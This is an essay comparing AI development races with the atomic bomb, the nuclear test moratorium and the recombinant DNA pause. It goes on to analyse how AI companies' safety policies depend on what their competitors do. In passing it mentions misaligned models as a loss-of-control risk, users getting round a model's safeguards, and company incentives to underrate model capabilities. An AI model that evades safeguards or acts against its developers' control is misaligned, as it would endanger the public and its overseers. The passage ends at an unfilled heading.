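Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only scientist to leave once it was clear there was no race with Germany. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The project's slow progress also weakened his fear of Germany, because if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

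Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral qualms about the work. Among those who did, many wanted to see whether the theory was right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These are one man's recollections after forty years, but they fit what happened. The project began out of fear of a rival, and by the time that fear faded, the project had other purposes, a huge budget and a weapon that was nearly ready.

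An AI developer that gives competition as its reason for continuing may also be motivated by investors, customers and its researchers' curiosity, so it might not slow down if it learned that its rivals were further behind than it thought. It could make its argument easier to check by stating in advance what evidence about its rivals would lead it to stop.

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible disaster that would have harmed every competitor. In summer 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The physicists calculated that the reaction was impossible, and work continued. Ord credits them for checking, but points out that secrecy prevented outside review and that they had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer.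 In 1954 American scientists made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

After 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs and wanted to know how long that would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, has collected the forecasts of scientists and officials, and Steury has traced those of the CIA's analysts:

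| Forecast made | By | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952–1955, at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Szilard | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960–1965, if the Soviets worked in secret |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | 1950–1953 |
| May 1948 | Compton | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
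| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Five days before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the CIA's analysts repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. William Burr (2009) found in declassified records that they gave the same estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then, an American weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

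The CIA's forecast had become less accurate as its analysts studied the question. They relied on the Soviet Union's apparent shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore on Soviet territory. In 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year in total. The analysts calculated that the plant's calcium could supply two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to run them. The Soviets had been mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about, and had learned to use poor ore.

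The people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how much uranium the Allies controlled, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The physicists thought mainly about the physics, which was easier. Gordin argues that their forecasts were closer partly by luck. The obstacles Groves named did slow the Soviets most, but he had not expected Stalin to force the whole economy towards the bomb at the expense of a poor population. Forecasters also kept saying that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away, even as the years went by.

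### How much espionage helped

Soviet spies supplied thousands of pages about the British and American work. In September 1941 they sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb, about when American scientists learned of the same findings. In 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb. Without spies, they might not have learned this until August 1945, when the Americans published an official report. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets a detailed design that they copied for their first bomb.

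Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Burr and Ord put the time saved at one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Klaus Fuchs's spying alone, but also the Soviet scientists' reply that the stolen material left them many questions to solve. Some of the material was also wrong, because when Fuchs left Los Alamos the Americans were pursuing a hydrogen bomb design that did not work. Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on that design "must have led to the same failure" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

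If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without it. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted about 1951, so they may have judged the Soviets' own abilities quite well and failed only to account for the espionage. The Soviets also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which removed the main risk of spending so much on one.

News of the Soviet test made the United States speed up. It was one reason for an April 1950 government report calling for a massive increase in military spending. The Soviets had kept their test secret partly to avoid provoking such a response.

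During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed that the Allies bring the Soviets into the atomic bomb project as partners to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea because he distrusted the Soviets. Ord notes that Bohr's plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had the most important secrets.

### Comparing the bomb with frontier AI

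Espionage is probably the most useful part of the comparison. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the wartime projects within about two months to two years, despite military security. He concludes that AI developers cannot plan to build a powerful system first and then use their lead to make it safe, because the lead may be gone by then. AI is also easier to copy in one respect, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviets still needed mines, reactors and factories after they had the design.

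The CIA's forecasts mistakenly relied on a shortage of uranium ore. American policy carries a similar risk because it relies on limiting China's access to advanced chips. A rival may find another supply or manage with less, and Chinese developers have already done both.

In other ways, nuclear weapons and frontier AI are very different. After 1945 the United States had one serious rival, while a frontier AI developer has several, at home and abroad. No company was selling atomic bombs, so a government could end a project by withdrawing its support, whereas AI companies also have money from customers and investors. A nuclear test gave clear proof of success, and the Americans detected the first Soviet one within days, but an AI company can train and use a model without outsiders noticing.

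Gordin adds that the forecasters of the 1940s had an easier task than people now trying to predict artificial general intelligence, because they were watching one country and already knew how to build an atomic bomb. Even so, they often failed to say whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Forecasts of when a rival will "catch up" in AI can be just as vague.

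### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout. On 31 March 1958, just after an intensive series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the other two to do the same. President Eisenhower was angry about the timing and went ahead with a series already planned for that summer. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) shows from American documents that he also had extra tests added in case he decided to stop afterwards.

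American officials disagreed about which side would gain from a halt to nuclear testing. The Defense Department accepted that the United States was ahead and that the Soviets would narrow the gap if testing continued. It still opposed a halt outside a wider, verified agreement, because the United States would have to abandon some weapons programmes. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought that the country with the lead would benefit from stopping. The same disagreement could arise over a joint AI pause, which would preserve the leader's advantage but also stop the leader from extending it.

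In July and August, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to discuss what monitors could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets did too.

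Each government made its own public promise to stop testing instead of signing a treaty, and could withdraw that promise if another government broke its own. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that autumn that the British and American promise applied as long as the Soviets set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect.

All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviets resumed testing and set off 17 explosions in September and October, then two more on 1 and 3 November, after the moratorium was due to begin. Eisenhower chose to overlook the November tests. He thought that in the rush there had been "more testing than thinking", and he still hoped that the Soviets would stop.

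### Detection and suspicion

Data from the last American tests undermined the moratorium almost as soon as it began. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that, according to the data, underground explosions could be detected only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. A country might therefore be able to secretly test a bomb larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. American negotiators pressed for more monitoring stations and for inspections on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the data turned out to be misleading, but by then the data had made an agreement harder to reach.

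Soviet leaders regarded inspection as spying, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the Soviets had been making "vastly exaggerated" claims about how many nuclear weapons they could deliver. Americans meanwhile feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour that did not exist. A rival that refuses inspection may therefore be hiding weakness, and the same could be true of an AI developer that won't let outsiders examine its unreleased models.

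The moratorium continued while the negotiations stalled. When the American promise expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test but did not resume. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* records that France held its first nuclear test in February 1960. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still did not test. That spring the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, but they lost the chance when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

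American officials increasingly worried about secret Soviet tests, although they had no proof of them. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested, because being caught would do them too much political damage. A month later a White House official, Robert Komer, wrote that the main military argument for resuming tests was the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret. Eisenhower had himself approved nuclear experiments with a yield of less than a pound of TNT, which would have been impossible to detect. It was debatable whether these counted as tests.

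### How the moratorium ended

When President Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States usually asked for 20. Kennedy came home looking for a way to leave the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would get the blame. In July his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to resume nuclear tests.

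The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. By the end of October it had tested two bombs of about 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology hosted by ICAAD. The United States resumed on 15 September with an underground series put together so quickly that it produced little useful data. The Soviets had presumably been preparing during the moratorium. No country had promised not to prepare. The two countries held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

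The nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months without inspections. According to McDonnell, it succeeded at first because officials thought that cheating would be easy to detect, weren't sure that either side would gain an advantage, and hoped to limit the arms race over the long term. It failed as they lost confidence on each point. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress undermines restraint.

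### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had first proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, but Khrushchev called it deceptive. After four more years of talks, the two sides still disagreed about inspections. The Americans had lowered their demand to 8 to 10 inspections a year and were willing to consider 5 or 6, but the Soviets would not accept more than 3. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both sides more eager to reach an agreement, so they left out underground tests and banned the kinds they could detect from outside each other's territory.

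The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing weapons through underground tests, while France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere.

An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and can often see when it builds a very large data centre, but they cannot easily see it testing new algorithms or using a model internally. Rules that covered only the visible activities would be easier to enforce, but companies would probably shift their efforts to the activities left uncovered. Training a model is also easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres.

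Eisenhower gave ten weeks' notice of the moratorium, and the testing programmes used all of it to rush through tests before the deadline. A developer with notice of a pause would have the same reason to start its largest training run early. The Soviets also returned to testing quickly after the moratorium. A developer could collect chips and data and plan its next model during a pause, so it would recover some of the lost time afterwards.

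The circumstances of the nuclear test moratorium made restraint easier than it would be in AI. Only three countries had nuclear weapons when it began, and none of them lost customers by stopping tests. The weapons laboratories and the military lobbied to resume testing, but they could not do so without their governments' permission.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher, telephoned Paul Berg, a biologist at Stanford University. Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the modified bacteria might cause cancer in people. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Berg agreed some months later to postpone the experiment, and Pollack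 later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb.

In 1973 other scientists found an easier way to splice genes, as the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation explains. Many laboratories could soon use it, so Berg's decision alone was not enough.

In April 1974 Berg met a small group of leading biologists, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. They wrote an open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international conference had assessed the risks. These experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses.

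Many scientists protested, but the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls it "widely accepted". That description is safer because nobody inspected the laboratories.

About 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

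### Why the biologists stopped and restarted together

The biologists were competing for credit, which probably made the moratorium easier to keep. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach, so cheating in secret brought little reward. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a secretly trained model by using it to write software or do research.

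Researchers also had to give up little under the recombinant DNA moratorium. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, so laboratories had plenty of other work, and it was due to end after a conference only months away. The people who called for it were pausing their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause did not work on the models whose training they wanted to pause.

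The recombinant DNA moratorium could end because scientists found precautions that most of them accepted. They already knew how to contain dangerous microbes and could apply similar methods to engineered ones. AI researchers have no equally trusted way to make a very capable model safe, so a pause that lasted until they found one would have no clear end date.

Frontier AI has far fewer competitors than recombinant DNA research had, because each AI developer needs enormous amounts of computing power. This is encouraging, since dozens of biology laboratories in several countries stopped even though their technique was cheap and easy to copy. But the biologists stopped before there was much money at stake. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, the year after Asilomar, whereas AI developers already depend on revenue from the technology they would be pausing.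 Even in biology, Asilomar did not become an easy model to follow. Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar* 25 years later that regulating new discoveries had become no easier.

### Is AI development an arms race?

Some people who think AI could be extremely dangerous expect the United States and China to treat its development as an arms race. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American leaders believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. The scenario also raises the questions that troubled the test-ban negotiators: whether two hostile countries could halt their research, and how each would check on the other. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction".

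Others object to the arms-race comparison itself. Asia Society argues that AI has no clear finish line, which is a good objection to the idea that one company or country can win outright. But nuclear weapons had no finish line either. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not give the United States control of the world, and the lack of a finish line did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from going on to race for hydrogen bombs and missiles.

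Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that believing in a race can start one. The missile gap supports this objection, and so do the events of 1942, when the Americans sped up their work on the bomb for fear of Germany, which was about to give up. They knew little about the German program and assumed that its scientists had done what they themselves would do. But the Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union when they relied on its shortage of a single material, and the Soviet bomb arrived years before most of them expected it. These cases therefore don't show that rivals are usually further behind than people fear.

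Ord draws lessons from the atomic bomb but doubts that AI must lead to the same kind of race. His reasons, given in 2022, were that the world was not close to total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies and universities might do much of the work. Companies still lead AI development, but the other two reasons have become weaker. Frontier models can now find and exploit serious software flaws, which makes them useful to armed forces, and American officials describe AI as a contest with China.

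Whether the comparison fits depends on which rival a developer has in mind. An American company's closest competitors are usually other American companies. They want customers more than military power, and a single government can make rules for all of them, much as the National Institutes of Health did for the biologists it funded. Chinese developers are outside that government's control, so restraining them too would require an agreement between states, which would face the same problems of detection and trust that ended the test moratorium.

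## What company safety policies say about competitors

Most frontier developers have published safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. Companies have made different choices about whether a promise to stop when precautions fall short still holds if rivals continue.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the policy's old and new versions and count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

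### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. If a model reached level 3 before the matching precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. Rivals' behaviour could change this only in an "extreme emergency", according to a footnote that Williams and Freund quote. The footnote's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help to prevent it.

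The second version, from October 2024, kept the promise. As amended in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds or the level 3 precautions were in place. But the exception now covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its precautions if another developer without equivalent ones passed a threshold or was "on track to imminently pass" one, so a forecast about a rival was enough to invoke the exception. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

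Anthropic also loosened the policy without referring to rivals. Under a May 2025 amendment, level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated level 3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. That may be right, but the amendment shows that a company can loosen its own policy without using an escape clause.

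The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The policy now lists measures Anthropic will take whatever other companies do, such as maintaining its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing regular Risk Reports on its models. It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

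| Version | What would trigger a pause or delay | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A dangerous capability arrives before the precautions for it | None, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | The same | Anthropic may lower its precautions if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | A model that automates AI research, in two situations defined by competitors | Decisive |

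### The commitments in the current version

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments about competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled, AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

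- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.
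- **A competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt the precaution at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a close rival is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell how careful the rival is. People usually make the argument from competition in these cases. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in them, and in April 2026 it added a note that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

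In the first commitment, Anthropic promises to use its lead to work on safety, but not to keep waiting once the lead is gone. In practice the lead would usually be short, and Anthropic could seldom have "clear evidence" that nobody else was about to catch up, because it cannot see rivals' unreleased models.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong future precautions and could weaken them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when the evidence about rivals is poor, because a company that couldn't tell what its rivals were doing had to keep its precautions under the old policy but has no duty to delay under the new one.

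These commitments may already apply. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The first commitment covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so an expectation could be enough to trigger it, but the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run later that month, Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards legislation he was proposing.

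### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety policy was that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the third version. The first is that its thresholds proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A company in this position has only weak evidence to persuade rivals or governments to stop too.

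The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strongest precautions looked impossible for one company to take alone. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underrate its models, because declaring that one had crossed a high threshold could force the company to pause. Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive and describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which they think is the best option.

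They also raise objections. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. It also gives up a strong warning signal, because a pause would have attracted attention and might have moved governments to act. A report that admits high risk while defending deployment would attract much less attention. Many people had believed the old promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now trust its commitments less. Other companies might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

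Williams and Freund's most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have made more promises on its own despite the collective problem. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for safety work, or required its board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. These would be a small burden compared with a pause, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave them out. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should also have campaigned harder for regulation. Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and none of its existing protections had become weaker.

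### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 has a very different competitor clause. The company worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

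The Charter treats a rival's progress as a reason to stop competing, whereas in most of the cases discussed so far it is a reason to hurry. The promise resembles zero enmity in the Armstrong model, in which a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut safety. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough, and it has never announced that any rival met those conditions. The clause is also harder to apply when several companies are a few weeks apart, since no project is clearly first. If two companies had the same clause, each might be obliged to help the other. OpenAI wrote the Charter as a non-profit, a year before it began taking money from investors who expect a return. An agreement between today's companies to stop competing would probably also face the antitrust problems that Felstead describes.

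OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is closer to Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defined "High" and "Critical" capability levels for each. OpenAI required adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also required them during development, and would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

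That version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI had to:

- "rigorously confirm" that this had happened;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

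OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one in the second version of Anthropic's policy, because a forecast that a rival is about to act would not satisfy the first condition. The fourth condition also limits how far OpenAI can go.

The second condition relies on reasoning about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. This reasoning is often sensible for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to provide it achieves little. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a misaligned model at OpenAI is an additional source of danger however careless its rivals are. Suppose each company's unsafe model independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A second such model raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so the second company adds almost as much risk as the first. A clause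 that covers both weapons and self-improvement therefore needs to treat misuse and loss of control differently.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" at which models could cause severe harm, and says the company may pause deployment or development if it lacks adequate precautions. The second version, in February 2025, described some precautions as "recommendations for the industry collectively", because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that Google's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. When Anthropic rewrote its policy a year later, it moved closer to a position Google had already taken. A third version of Google's framework, in September 2025, extended its safety reviews to large-scale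 internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes if Meta could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this limit implicitly depended on rivals, because once a rival's model made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it. A rival's release could then relax Meta's limit without any decision or announcement by Meta.

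xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mostly used test scores. For example, a model had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, and answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous questions. Those limits did not depend on other companies. They were easy to check, but a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass, so a limit that ignores rivals is not necessarily strict.

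### Who judges that a rival has moved

Each company applies its own clause, and it is judging competitors whose success would cost it money.

| Clause | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent precautions | Anthropic would make a case for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, sometimes with further approval | "Clear" or "strong" evidence before a delay becomes a duty | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
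| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has acted | A public acknowledgement |
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | A rival is probably within two years of success | Nothing specified |

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. It might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but defend going ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway. In that case, it must explain in a report how its capabilities and precautions compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. These checks are useful, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

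Publication may also come too late for rivals to respond. Anthropic can wait up to six months, until its next Risk Report, to report a change in its precautions. The average lag between American companies in the Epoch data was 2.6 months, so a rival could reach the same capability before learning of the change. Changes to the policy itself become public sooner, but Anthropic need only publish them by the day they take effect, which leaves no time for objections.

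Even a company's judgement of its own models can be disputed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, which is its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. If people with the private data can't settle the question, a rival with only the public report probably can't either.

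Anthropic also changed the definition twice within five months of introducing it. It first clarified that the doubling meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rival that promised to slow down once Anthropic reached the threshold would have been relying on a definition that kept changing.

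Competition also makes evidence scarcer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, but rivals need some of the same information to make their own restraint conditional on Anthropic's. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by reviewing the private data and publishing only its conclusions, if rivals trust the evaluator.

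### Two companies with the same clause

An example shows how clauses that permit lower safeguards can interact. Companies A and B each have safeguards that score 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If either judges that the other's safeguards are weaker than its own, it may reduce its own to one point above the other's. Each sees only part of what the other does and underrates the other's safeguards by three points.

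| Step | What the company believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| B assesses A | A is at 5 | B goes from 8 to 6 |
| A assesses B | B is at 3 | A goes from 8 to 4 |
| B assesses A | A is at 1 | B goes from 6 to 2 |

Both companies think they are still the more careful one. If *e* is the amount by which each underrates the other and *m* is the margin it keeps, then

new level = rival's true level − *e* + *m*

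The safeguards keep falling as long as *e* is larger than *m*. A clause that lets a company match its rival leaves no margin, so any underrating of the rival's safeguards starts the decline. Felstead observes that every company may think itself more careful than its competitors, which suggests that companies would often underrate their rivals.

If A and B assess each other correctly, both keep safeguards worth 8. But if a third company releases a comparable model with safeguards worth 4, A and B may both drop to 5, the lowest level the margin allows. They may do this even though the third company hasn't persuaded them that weaker safeguards are adequate.

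Advance notice of a change would help prevent the errors. If B had to announce its finding a month before acting on it, A could show that its safeguards were at 8, not 5. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change publicly is a step in this direction, but its April 2025 framework set no notice period.

Each company could instead promise to match the other whenever the other's safeguards are stronger. If A is at 8 and B is at 4, B must then rise to 8. Anthropic's third commitment works roughly this way, as long as the better precaution is affordable. But if B still underrates A's safeguards by three points, it will rise only to 5. Underrating a rival therefore weakens safeguards under both kinds of clause.

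A promise to match has a different problem when both companies start low. If A and B are both at 4, both are keeping their promises and neither has to move. This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, which here are 4 and 8. One company can break the deadlock by moving first and proving it. Alternatively, each can promise to reach 8 by a fixed date if the other makes the same promise, so neither has to move first. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if others verifiably did so is a similar conditional promise, but it has no date.

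Anthropic's second commitment applies only if every competitor at or near the frontier gives convincing evidence of its safety, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of giving that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A promise to match the most careful competitor would avoid this problem, but the company making it would risk falling behind less careful ones.

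A threat to lower safeguards can also encourage restraint, as the threat of renewed racing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. B gains less from weakening its safeguards if it knows that A will respond by weakening its own. The threat works only if B knows about it in advance and expects A to notice the change quickly and judge it correctly. When companies misjudge each other, the same threat leads to the decline shown in the table.

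Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether each case is good enough. Independent auditors would do this voluntarily until governments act. A company would then no longer have to estimate its rivals' safeguards from what they choose to publish, or decide for itself when its own promise applies.

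## Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model while others catch up

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic expected others to build similar models soon, and concluded that defenders should have this ability before attackers did. By contrast, some company safety policies treat a rival's expected progress as a reason to relax precautions.

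### What the model could do

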